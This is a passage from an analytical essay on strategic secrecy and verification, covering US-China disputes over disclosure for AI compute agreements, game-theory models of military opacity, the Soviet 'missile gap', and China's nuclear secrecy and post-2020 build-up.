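How much a state loses from each additional disclosure also depends on how well the inspecting state can analyze it. If the United States has better AI, it could probably draw more conclusions than China from the same number of records. Equal access would then favor the United States even if both sides had the same secrets to protect.

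### What each side has said about disclosure

Chinese objections to disclosure have focused on American rules for selling chips. In early 2026 the US Commerce Department drafted an export rule that would have sorted chip buyers worldwide by order size, but it withdrew the draft in March. Yao and Li, the Fudan University researchers, used press leaks and existing American practice to work out what buyers would have had to reveal. An order of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would probably have needed prior approval from the US government. The buyer would have had to disclose the data center's purpose, its business model, who rented its compute, and the architecture of the models it ran. American officials might also have claimed the right to enter data centers abroad, examine the servers and read their operating logs.

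Yao and Li called this "one-way transparency". They wrote that a company that refused to disclose its customers would not get chips, and one that agreed might lose its customers' trust. They were defending buyers in Europe and Southeast Asia as well as China's interests, and some of what they described was a forecast of how officials would apply the draft. Reciprocal inspections under a treaty would address the complaint about one-way disclosure but not the complaint about commercial secrets, which resembles the one Mahley made on behalf of American companies in 2001.

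On September 28, 2026, Liu Chong proposed a narrower kind of openness, according to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*. Liu directs a research center at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. He suggested that the two countries agree on terms for AI risks, including what counts as dangerous autonomy, when a model's behavior is a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share model weights or core technology. He also wanted American companies to publish more about their risks, arguing that most advanced American models are closed to outsiders.

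Liu was writing about managing AI risks, so his exclusions don't show whether Beijing would disclose chip numbers. Washington loses nothing by excluding parameters, and doing so protects American companies more than Chinese ones, many of which publish theirs. Factory yields, however, could easily count as core technology. CNA also reported that China, unlike Anthropic, had not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, and that it relies on outside testing and state-backed standards.

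American positions exclude similar things. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wanted the new dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices and to exclude export controls and access to American models. That would protect American models but leave China without any assurance about how Washington would use information on Chinese supply routes.

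Daley expects such fears to reinforce each other. A state that worries about spying restricts what it will show, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increases the fear of spying.

Daley's example is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should tolerate, not technical calculations. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the only ones that needed intrusive inspection. A compute agreement could similarly limit large clusters that satellites can see and leave total chips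 unlimited.

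## Why a weaker state may gain from secrecy

Inspections can harm a state by revealing more than its technical and commercial secrets. If a rival overestimates a government's strength, that mistake may be part of what keeps the government safe, and an accurate count would correct it. *Truth or Dare*, a study of nuclear secrecy by Oliker, Stärk and colleagues (2023), says that a weaker country has nothing to gain from revealing its weaknesses.

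Strategic opacity is a state's deliberate secrecy about the size, location or quality of its capabilities in order to gain security. It differs from bluffing, which involves a false claim. A state that refuses to say how many missiles it has is being opaque, while one that claims 500 and has five is bluffing. The two often go together, since a bluff lasts only as long as nobody can check it.

Ambiguity about intentions concerns when a state would fight. A government can publish its exact number of warheads and still leave its rivals guessing about what would make it use them. Ordinary military secrecy, such as hiding the date of an attack, helps a state win a battle. A state uses opacity to influence its rival's decisions before any battle, such as whether to attack.

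### Hiding locations and hiding numbers

A state can protect its forces by keeping their location secret. Oliker and colleagues point out that revealing where its missile submarines or mobile launchers were would undermine a state's ability to retaliate after an attack. Keeping the number of its forces secret also lets an opponent overestimate them, and so fear forces the state does not have.

Suppose a rival will attack only if it expects two or fewer missiles to survive its first strike. A state with 20 missiles is safe if the rival can find only ten of them, even if the rival knows the total. A state with two missiles is in danger however well it hides them, unless the rival is unsure of the total. If the rival cannot find any missiles and thinks the state is equally likely to have two or twelve, it expects seven to survive and does not attack.

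The state with 20 missiles could declare its total and lose little, but the state with two would lose all its protection if its rival had an accurate count. Secrecy about numbers is also harder to restore than secrecy about location. A launcher that a satellite has spotted can move the same night, but a state whose total has leaked can restore the doubt only by building more missiles or persuading its rival that it has.

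### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

In 1992 the economist Joel Sobel modeled secrecy between states whose strength was fixed and found that weak states benefit from it, while strong states dislike it. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, let the weak state choose whether to arm and found that a strong state can also benefit from its rival's secrecy.

In their model, a small power starts without advanced weapons and can pay for an attempt to get them, which may fail. The big power cannot see whether the small power tried or succeeded. The small power then decides whether to admit inspectors, who cost almost nothing and never make mistakes, and the big power decides whether to attack. The big power's leader may be a dove, who never attacks, a hawk, who always does, or an opportunist, who attacks only if the small power lacks the weapons. The small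 power does not know which type it faces. The big power knows there is a small chance that the small power's leader would share the weapons with terrorists, and such a leader always tries to get them.

Without inspections, some opportunists hold back from attacking an unarmed state because it might be armed, so the state has less reason to pay for weapons. If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed state can expect opportunists to attack, so it tries to arm. The big power would not need this secrecy if others believed its promise to leave an unarmed state alone, but nobody would.

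The result depends on the relative cost of arming, which Baliga and Sjöström define as the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success and by the value of the weapons in a war. The table applies their formulas to invented values, assuming that a third of possible big-power leaders would attack an unarmed state, about one in twenty would attack an armed one, and half of all attempts to arm succeed.

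| Relative cost of arming | Small power under full inspection | Small power without inspection | Effect of secrecy on the big power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.19 | Always tries to arm | Always tries to arm | Opportunists lose |
| 0.19 to 0.24 | Always tries to arm | Sometimes tries | Hawks and doves gain, some opportunists lose |
| 0.24 to 0.30 | Always tries to arm | Sometimes tries | Every kind of leader gains |
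| Above 0.30 | Does not try | Sometimes or never tries | No gain |

When arming costs 0.27, secrecy cuts the chance that an ordinary small-power leader tries to arm from 100% to 47%. But the big power attacks in 27% of cases instead of 19%, because some opportunists take the risk without knowing whether the small power is armed. The small power still gains slightly, but only because it spends less on weapons. With other values it would lose, and Baliga and Sjöström note that secrecy can be good for the big power and bad for the small one.

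The big power in this model can only attack or refrain, so it cannot respond to doubt by building more weapons. The small power starts with no weapons, and an attack removes the threat completely. The model therefore fits a country on the verge of getting nuclear weapons better than it fits a large state that already has a smaller stock than its rival.

Baliga and Sjöström's main example is Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no banned weapons but would not dispel outside doubts because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. Coe and Vaynman attribute his obstruction to fear of spies and plotters, and he may well have had both motives. The doubt did not prevent the 2003 invasion. Baliga and Sjöström also mention a kind of leader who would leave an unarmed state alone but attack an armed one that might share its weapons, and doubt makes such a leader more likely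 to attack.

*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a state with two enemies, one that would attack if the state were weak and one that would strike first if it were growing strong. Whether ambiguity is the best policy depends on how hawkish the two enemies are and how accurate their intelligence is. Iraq under Saddam Hussein was in roughly this position, with Iran on its border and the United States watching for weapons.

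### Looking weak on purpose

Strong states sometimes hide their strength as well. In late November 1950, American commanders in Korea thought they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese troops. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 into North Korea, and its counterattack broke the American-led offensive. A visible deployment might have deterred the Americans from advancing. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) offers a reason why a state would give up that chance at deterrence.

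In Slantchev's model, one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and its rival accepts or goes to war. Only the first state knows whether it is strong or weak. Before fighting, the rival can pay for extra forces, which are worth the price only against a strong opponent. A large demand reveals strength, so if the rival rejects it, the strong state has to fight a prepared enemy. A strong state will therefore sometimes make a small demand, which gains less but keeps the rival unprepared.

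Suppose, as an invented example, that a rival will pay for extra forces if it thinks the chance that its opponent is strong is above one in three, and that it starts by thinking the chance is one in two. A strong state then poses as weak half the time by making a small demand. A rival that sees a small demand puts the chance at exactly one in three and does not arm. A weak state also gains, because the rival cannot rule out that the small demand comes from a strong state. With plausible values for the costs of war, the weak state can get 45% of what is in dispute instead of 35%.

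In Slantchev's model, trying to look strong is risky for a weaker state because apparent strength makes the rival arm. A weak state that successfully poses as strong gets better terms if the rival gives in, but faces a better-armed enemy if it does not. Slantchev also suggests that democracies may bargain at a disadvantage because their open politics make it hard to hide how determined they are. His model has only one demand, and the rival arms only after talks fail, so it does not cover years of competition in which one state's secrecy might lead the other to build.

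### What to show and what to hide

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) covers weapons and methods that may stop working once an enemy knows about them. In the 1960s the United States was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told Moscow, the United States needed years to recover part of that ability.

In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) study long peacetime competitions, in which a state may gain more politically from showing a capability than it loses militarily. They ask whether the state could replace the capability and how easily its rival could counter it. By these tests, a state should hide a capability that is unique and easy to counter, such as an alleged American program of the early 1980s to disrupt the Soviet command system. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio messages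 to show that Moscow was lying about how its forces had shot down a Korean airliner. The interception method was not unique, and the Soviet air defense forces would have found it hard to change their procedures.

In his review of that article, *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) objects that a state can often reveal a capability while keeping secret how it works. For example, a navy can show that it can hit ships at a certain distance without revealing how its missiles find them. He adds that a weapon too secret to practice with may fail when a state needs it.

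Green and Long's argument is qualitative, and the Cold War case they examine most closely is the American hunt for Soviet submarines. They write about hiding strengths and do not say whether a state should hide a shortage. Their tests do explain why a weaker state would hide the locations of its missiles even if it wanted everyone to know it had them. It has few to spare, and a rival that knows where a missile is can counter it by aiming at it.

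### The Soviet Union, 1955 to 1961

At a summit in Geneva on July 21, 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military facilities and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory without limit. The study *Open Skies*, named after the proposal, describes the offer as a test of how serious Moscow was about disarmament and, if it succeeded, a way to lift Soviet secrecy.

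Charles Bohlen (1955), the American ambassador to Moscow, recorded in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* that Khrushchev's reaction that evening was "100 percent negative". Khrushchev argued that overflights would do nothing for disarmament and would only let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. Eisenhower replied that Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defense minister, would have paid a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. The Soviets answered that this was true in wartime.

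According to the Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower told his advisers a week later that Khrushchev also considered the proposal impractical and mainly propaganda. Khrushchev had a point, since Eisenhower reportedly admitted later that he had known Moscow would refuse. But Khrushchev also had reason to want secrecy, because the Soviet Union had few bombers that could reach the United States, and photographs would have shown how few there were and where they were based. In March 1956 Washington suggested a trial in a strip of each country 300 miles long and 100 miles wide, and Moscow refused that too.

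From July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union. They flew about two dozen missions over Soviet territory before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, and they left much of the country unseen. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. Khrushchev began to describe a missile force that he did not have. In November 1959 he told Soviet journalists that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. American intelligence agencies did not take his word for it, but they could not rule out a large force, so they estimated what Soviet industry could build.

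| Date of the American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960 and 500 by 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

In 1961 the Soviet Union had four operational launch pads at Plesetsk, or about six counting those at its test range. American estimates of Soviet missile strength fell largely because of satellites. In August 1960 an American satellite returned the first usable film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. On October 21, 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, said in a speech that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by striking first.

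Secrecy had given Moscow about four years, so Khrushchev could wait for a better missile instead of deploying large numbers of the first one, which was huge and took hours to fuel. In January 1960 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 1.2 million men, citing the new missiles as justification. This resembles Baliga and Sjöström's result, in which doubt about a state's arsenal takes the place of spending on weapons. Khrushchev had less success using that doubt to win concessions. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, but they stayed.

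Some of the danger that deterrence by doubt is supposed to prevent appeared once the United States learned how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. In September 1961, during another crisis over Berlin, Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, studied how a small surprise attack might destroy most of the Soviet long-range force. President Kennedy did not adopt the plan. It would have made little sense if the Soviet Union had possessed the 140 to 200 missiles that American intelligence had expected it to have by then. In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he did so partly to make up quickly for having so few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

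Moscow also helped bring about the American build-up. An article from the Naval Submarine League, which supports the American submarine force, attributes the faster production of American strategic weapons to Sputnik, the "spurious missile gap" and Khrushchev's pronouncements. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and accelerated the Polaris and Minuteman missile programs in early 1961. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 missiles on Polaris submarines.

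Soviet secrecy cannot explain all of the American missile buildup, because the United States kept building after it knew the missile gap did not exist, and the military services and Congress had their own reasons to want more missiles. But Robert McNamara, defense secretary throughout the buildup, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

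### When rivals assume the worst

McNamara's admission illustrates the main objection to strategic opacity. Mahnken and Evans (2019) explain in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Limited Great Power Conflict* that a government that does not know the size of a rival's arsenal cannot tell whether the rival could destroy its forces in a first strike. It may respond by expanding its forces and protecting them better. If the stronger state wants four times as many missiles as its rival, and believes a rival with 10 has 50, it will build 200 instead of 40. The weaker state then has a twentieth of its rival's force instead of a quarter.

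Secrecy does not help the weaker state if the stronger one can build quickly and cheaply, as the United States could in 1961. A stronger state that is short of money or factories may have to be cautious instead. Mahnken and Evans also note that rivals sometimes make concessions to reduce their uncertainty, as governments did to learn more about the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea.

Doubt about a weaker state's strength helps it most when it uses the time to build real forces, because the rival's build-up outlasts the doubt. Khrushchev's secrecy failed before his new missiles were ready in large numbers, and by then the American programs were under way.

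A weaker state probably gives its rival more reason to arm by boasting than by staying silent. Silence leaves the rival's planners to argue over incomplete evidence, while a leader who claims to build 250 rockets a year gives the planners who want more weapons a quotation for their budget requests. China said much less about its nuclear forces, which stayed small for decades.

Secrecy is also risky, because a rival may decide that it hides weakness. Oliker and colleagues argue that secrecy restrains rivals who overestimate a state's strength and resolve, but makes escalation more likely when rivals underestimate them. A secretive state cannot choose which mistake its rival will make, so it has good reason to reveal enough to prevent a dangerous underestimate.

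A state that hides only the locations of its forces can still publish their total. That gives its rival less reason to imagine a larger force, and the state can keep enough missiles out of reach to retaliate. This works only if the true total is large enough to deter an attack, and a state that hides its numbers may do so because its total is too small.

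## China's secrecy about its nuclear forces

Unlike Khrushchev, Chinese leaders mostly kept quiet about the size of their nuclear force. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and kept a small arsenal until about 2020. It still publishes no official data on its nuclear forces, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group.

China's arsenal was small partly by choice and partly because the country was poor. In 1961 Mao Zedong told the British field marshal Bernard Montgomery that if American nuclear weapons were like ten fingers, China's would be one finger at most. Liu Chong explains in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a Carnegie Endowment collection, that China wanted the weapons to stop other nuclear powers from blackmailing it. Its leaders did not expect to fight a nuclear war, so they needed only enough weapons to make an attacker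 hesitate.

### How doubt protects a small force

Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, has explained in the most detail how so few weapons could deter anyone. His *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) builds on the idea of first-strike uncertainty, the chance that a state that attacks first will still suffer nuclear retaliation. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, argued that an attacker needs to destroy very nearly all of its enemy's weapons to be safe.

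Wu contrasts first-strike uncertainty with assured retaliation, in which some weapons would survive even a surprise attack with no warning. He lists four ways to achieve it:

- build so many weapons that an attacker cannot destroy them all
- keep at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea
- keep missiles in silos on alert, ready to launch before the enemy's warheads land
- keep mobile missiles moving at random

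In 2013 China did none of these. It had about 240 warheads, its submarines were noisy, and its mobile missiles spent peacetime in garrisons or tunnels. China stored most of its warheads at separate bases from its missiles, so crews would have needed some warning of an attack to fit them in time.

China relied on hiding its missiles instead. If warned of an attack, crews would drive them from the tunnels to concealed sites and then to prepared launch sites. They trained to stop and camouflage their vehicles whenever a foreign satellite was due overhead. Wu does not claim this would have worked perfectly. A single unit with the DF-21, a medium-range missile, needed six service trucks, which made it easier to spot. An attacker could also have collapsed the tunnel entrances and trapped the missiles inside.

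Chinese leaders could have made retaliation more certain by keeping their missiles armed and ready, but they preferred to keep tight political control over the warheads. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, adds in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* (2015) that a higher alert level would have made an accidental launch more likely. He argues that China weighs such accidents as heavily as enemy attacks.

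Chinese experts reject comparisons with more open nuclear powers. The United States and the Soviet Union could give each other the coordinates of their silos because each had far too many missiles for the other to destroy. Britain and France can publish how many missiles they have because each always has at least one submarine hidden at sea. Wu argues in his chapter in the Carnegie collection that China had neither protection, so disclosing its numbers and locations would have helped an enemy plan a disarming strike.

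### Public intentions and secret numbers

Beijing argues that states should be transparent about their intentions but that each should decide for itself what to reveal about its weapons. In 2009 Qian Lihua, a general in the defense ministry, called transparency about strategic intent the most important kind. In its report to the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China described its nuclear strategy as "consistent, open and transparent". It added that any disclosure should be voluntary and should respect the principle of "undiminished security for all".

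China's most advertised nuclear policy is its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which it has made since 1964 and repeated in a white paper in November 2025. White papers have also described the force in general terms, without revealing how many weapons China had. One in 2000 called the force "small but effective". Another, in 2008, described how the missile force would raise its alert level as a crisis grew worse. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear arsenals, considered that paper unusually open for China, despite its shortcomings.

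Chinese scholars often defend the formula by pointing out that Americans worry about North Korea's nuclear weapons but not about Britain's larger arsenal. The usual Western answer is that a government can change its intentions overnight, or lie about them, while its forces take years to change. Both points are reasonable, but the Western one matters more to a planner, because nobody can confirm a promise not to strike first until a war is under way.

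Even honest statements of intention can mislead. China has long pledged not to join a nuclear arms race. According to Li, "arms race" in Chinese usage means a contest for global dominance, so the pledge does not rule out building more missiles if American missile defenses threaten China's ability to retaliate. Li wrote this in 2015, before most of the recent build-up, so his readers had some warning of it. An American who took the pledge in its English sense would have felt deceived by the build-up.

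Wu argues in his chapter that disclosing exact numbers, storage sites, or the precise range and accuracy of missiles would help an attacker, but disclosing the rough size of the arsenal or the names of new missiles would not. Announcing missile tests, he adds, could strengthen deterrence by showing that the weapons work. He therefore recommended that Beijing publish a white paper with an upper limit on its warheads, which he suggested might be 300 or 500, but Beijing has not done so.

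### How much doubt was enough

Some uncertainty about whether China could retaliate with nuclear weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from threatening to attack its nuclear bases during a border conflict in 1969. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier and had bombers and short-range missiles that could deliver a few nuclear weapons. On September 11, Premier Zhou Enlai met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport and told him that such an attack would mean war and that China would fight to the end. A Chinese government statement in October threatened a revolutionary war by 700 million people. Beijing was relying on its population and territory more than on its nuclear weapons.

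According to Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty*, an earlier version of his article, Washington and Moscow began to think in the mid-1970s that China could retaliate. By then China had deployed the DF-3, a mobile missile with a range of about 2,650 kilometers. Chinese leaders were not confident that they could retaliate until the mid-1980s, when their missile units could launch without outside help. Foreign analysts rarely know whether a deployed missile is ready to fire, so Wu thinks they assumed that China's were.

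If this chronology is right, secrecy gave China about ten years of deterrence that its leaders did not think its forces could provide. But relations with the United States also improved greatly in those years, and by the 1980s the two countries were almost allies against the Soviet Union. The United States did not attack, but this is therefore only weak evidence that doubt about China's forces deterred it.

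Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's ability to retaliate after a first strike by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that retaliation "has been and remains far from assured", and concluded that China sets a very low bar for deterrence. According to a Center for Global Security Research (2019) summary of an earlier talk on the same model, the United States was highly unlikely to push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical resources.

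The conclusion that China set a low bar for deterrence is less certain than the finding that its force was vulnerable. China worked for decades to make its missiles harder to destroy, which suggests that its leaders accepted a weak deterrent partly because they could not yet afford a better one.

The table uses invented numbers, not Wu's, to show how much the secrecy of missile locations could matter. It compares an attacker that has a 90% chance of locating each missile with one that knows where all of them are. In both cases, the attacker fires two warheads at every missile it locates, which destroys the missile 99% of the time.

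| Chinese missiles | Expected survivors if the attacker finds 90% | Chance that at least one survives | Expected survivors if the attacker finds all | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 100 | 10.9 | over 99% | 1.0 | 63% |
| 300 | 32.7 | over 99% | 3.0 | 95% |

If an attacker has a complete list of missile locations, the chance of retaliation from a force of 20 missiles falls from 90% to 18%. Whether 18% would still deter an attack is a matter of judgment. Denis Healey, a former British defense secretary, thought a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter Moscow, but he was describing doubt about whether Washington would choose to use a huge arsenal, whereas China might have had no missiles left to use.

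The 90% figure is also favorable to China because it assumes that the attacker finds or misses each missile separately. An intelligence breakthrough might reveal the whole force at once. If the attacker had a 90% chance of finding all 20 missiles and a 10% chance of finding none, the expected number of survivors would still be 2.2, but the chance of any retaliation would be only 26%.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States could destroy all of China's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike. Wu answered that they had assumed perfect intelligence. He pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, with no evidence that it destroyed a single launcher. He acknowledged that this comparison overstates how well China's missiles would survive, since American intelligence watches them far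 more closely in peacetime than it ever watched Iraq's.

### The build-up since 2020

The Pentagon estimated that China had about 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024, and projected more than 1,000 by 2030. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) reports these figures and the discovery in 2021 of three new missile fields, near Yumen, Hami and Ordos. Satellite images showed hundreds of silos under construction there. Emma Cheng wrote the paper at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons.

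China's warhead total is still uncertain, because nobody outside China knows how many of the new silos hold missiles. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025), an independent estimate hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, could reproduce the Pentagon's figure of 600 from observable forces only by assigning warheads to a significant number of those silos. It also disputed the Pentagon's description of the warheads as "operational", since China probably stores nearly all of them away from its launchers. By late 2026 both estimates were also dated, because the arsenal was growing so quickly.

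Satellites have therefore revealed where the silos are but not which ones hold missiles, and this uncertainty could help China. Suppose it has 300 silos and has put missiles in 100 of them. An attacker aiming two warheads at each target would need 200 if it knew which silos were full and 600 if it did not. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, so 600 would have been more than a third of the American total. It is unclear whether China planned this effect, since it may intend to fill every silo.

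### Three-way talks

New START expired on February 5, 2026. The United States had long wanted China to join any successor treaty. China explained its refusal most clearly around 2020, when Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told a Russian newspaper that expecting China to join such talks was "unreasonable and unrealistic", according to the South China Morning Post. He also said "a certain degree of ambiguity" about China's numbers was necessary for its nuclear strategy, especially when a hostile United States had 6,000 warheads.

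Fu's argument about size goes back at least to 1993, when a Chinese legislator, Peng Qingyuan, told an international conference that the countries with the largest arsenals had an obligation to disclose first. The American arsenal was about ten times as large as China's, based on Fu's figure for the United States and the Pentagon's later figure for China. The gap has probably narrowed since, and it would narrow further if the Pentagon's forecast for 2030 proved right, so the argument will become harder to make.

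Beijing also has little reason to disclose first now that New START has expired. American and Russian negotiators could once cite their own data exchanges as the standard for others to follow. No treaty on long-range forces now requires either country to give the other such data, so Beijing can more easily ask why it should disclose its own.

Even if all three states were willing to count their warheads, a three-way treaty would need a rule for which ones to count. In 2011 Li Bin pointed out that China's total would be almost zero under the rules of American and Russian treaties, which covered deployed warheads, because China kept its warheads away from its missiles. A limit based on those rules would barely constrain China. A rule that included stored warheads would cover the Chinese force, but it would require inspections, which China has always refused, at storage sites that are among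 the places it most wants to hide.

Washington has never clearly said whether it accepts that China can retaliate against it or wants to keep the ability to destroy most of China's force, and Chinese experts complain about this lack of openness. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts who thought that something must be seriously wrong if the United States could not answer the question "do you accept mutual vulnerability or not?" An American answer might do more to reduce Chinese secrecy than repeated requests for the size of China's arsenal, although a promise not to seek a disarming capability would be as hard to check as China's promise not to strike first.

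### Whether a larger arsenal needs less secrecy

Li Bin predicted that as Chinese weapons became harder to destroy, their safety would come to depend on hiding their locations ("geographical ambiguity") instead of their number ("quantitative ambiguity"). The Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020) similarly argued that mobile missiles and missile submarines should make China increasingly confident that it could retaliate after a first strike.

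The invented numbers above support Li's argument. An attacker that could find only 90% of China's 300 missiles would leave about 33 intact on average, whether or not it knew the total. If it knew where all of them were, only three would survive on average. If each missile carried one warhead, missile defenses that could stop ten warheads would probably stop all three survivors but would let more than 20 of the 33 through. As American defenses improve, China has more reason to hide its missiles' locations, even with a much larger force.

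China could also reduce its dependence on secrecy by launching faster. Cheng thinks it is probably adopting an "early warning counterstrike" posture, which would let it fire missiles after detecting an attack but before the warheads landed. Silos that the enemy can see would then be less of a weakness. Wu called this approach dangerous because China might launch on a false alarm. It is also unlikely to add much to China's deterrent, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper.

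China's recent behavior fits only part of Li's prediction. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed land-based, submarine-launched and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time, a clear signal that it could retaliate in several ways. But it did not announce how many warheads it had, although revealing 600 or more would be much safer than revealing 200 would have been.

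China may be secretive partly because its arsenal is growing. A government in the middle of a build-up might not want to publish a total that its rivals could use to justify their own build-ups, or set a limit that it expects to break. If Beijing had taken Wu's advice and published a limit of 300, and the Pentagon's estimates are roughly right, it would have had to break that limit publicly by 2024, which is why the limit would have been useful to Washington.

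### Worst-case planning in Washington

Cheng argues that China's secrecy also makes American officials assume the worst. Because they are unsure where the nuclear build-up is heading, she writes, some have concluded that China has abandoned its no-first-use policy and wants an arsenal as large as America's. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, the head of American nuclear forces, called the build-up a "strategic breakout" and said that he could drive a truck through China's no-first-use policy.

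She found from Chinese military writings and deployments that China still appears to follow its no-first-use policy and probably does not seek parity, although she thinks it is probably considering more tactical nuclear weapons, which armies would use on or near a battlefield. She concedes that its leaders might reconsider no first use if they faced a threat to their survival. If she is right, some American officials have overestimated the Chinese threat, and more openness from China might have corrected them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agrees that the new silos and submarines have pushed outsiders' forecasts toward the high end.

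Wu concedes part of this in his chapter, writing that secrecy had led some foreign scholars to believe that China had many more weapons than it did, and therefore to oppose cuts in their own countries' arsenals. A research team at Georgetown University had suggested 3,000 warheads, and a retired Russian general 1,600 to 1,800.

Wu mainly replied that outsiders had no excuse for such numbers, because they could calculate a maximum from the amount of nuclear material China had produced. His 2013 article used an estimate of 1.8 tons of weapons-grade plutonium and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium. If each warhead used 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium, the plutonium was enough for 450 warheads and the uranium for 640. Assuming half the material was held in reserve, he concluded that China had 200 to 300 warheads.

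The plutonium estimate Wu used was a good answer to a claim of 3,000 warheads, but it does not settle the argument today. At 4 kilograms each, the Pentagon's figure of 600 warheads would require 2.4 tons of plutonium, a third more than that estimate. China may have had more plutonium than outsiders thought, it may have produced more since, its warheads may need less than 4 kilograms each, or the Pentagon's figure may be too high. Each possibility would change the estimate of the most warheads China could have in 2030, and without Chinese data an American planner will be inclined to choose the highest.

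Other Chinese scholars doubt that openness would calm Washington. Chen Zhou wrote that until the two countries trusted each other more, Western governments would find reasons to accuse China however much it disclosed. Guo Rui found that Western media gave China more credit for military transparency when their own countries were on friendlier terms with Beijing, regardless of actual improvements in openness. Wu adds that transparency can solve only problems that come from misunderstanding, and he thinks the main problem between the two countries is how the United States will adjust to China's rise.

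These are fair arguments against expecting too much from disclosure, but they do not refute Cheng's narrower point that American officials are making specific mistakes that certain facts could correct. Although an exact warhead count would not end the rivalry, it would make it harder to falsely claim that China was close to parity.

### Habit, bureaucracy and prestige

Some Chinese secrecy has little to do with protecting missiles. According to Wu's chapter, China did not put the headquarters of its missile force on any map or disclose its address, even though it had invited two American defense secretaries and other senior officials to visit. Foreigners sometimes saw weapons before the Chinese public did. The navy showed the destroyer *Guangzhou* to Russian visitors in 2007 but not to Chinese visitors until 2010, a delay that deterrence theory does not explain.

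Wu blames habit for much of this secrecy. In the dangerous decades after 1949, the government classified everything connected with the military, and many of the rules remained after the danger had passed. Officials had no procedure for declassifying most secrets, and no department gained anything by releasing one. Wu also blames a closed political culture in which citizens could not force the government to disclose much. A regulation on open government that took effect in 2008 required annual reports, but the defense ministry had still not published any.

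Political habits may matter more under Xi Jinping. Cheng cites Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, who argues that a smaller and more loyal circle around Xi has left Chinese experts less room to debate nuclear policy. Cheng thinks that even some Chinese officials may not know Xi's reasons for the build-up. If so, Beijing's policy of being open about its intentions has a weakness even when its officials are honest, because those who explain the intentions abroad may not know them.

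Prestige gives leaders a reason to show off new missiles at parades, but it also makes them reluctant to publish a number that looks small beside the American one. Wu's account of China's leaks suggests that no single policy governs what becomes public. In 2014 a provincial environmental agency revealed the DF-41, a new long-range missile, in a routine progress report, which soon disappeared from its website. A confidential textbook on missile operations ended up in American university libraries. Local newspapers have revealed the movements of missile brigades by reporting on visits from town officials.

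None of this disproves the military explanation. Habit and bureaucracy explain the hidden addresses and missing reports well, but the need to survive a first strike better explains the tunnels, the camouflage and the silence about warhead storage. It is hardest to tell which explanation applies to the secrecy about the total number of warheads. A larger force should make that number safer to publish, so the longer Beijing keeps it secret as the force grows, the stronger the case that habit or politics is the reason.

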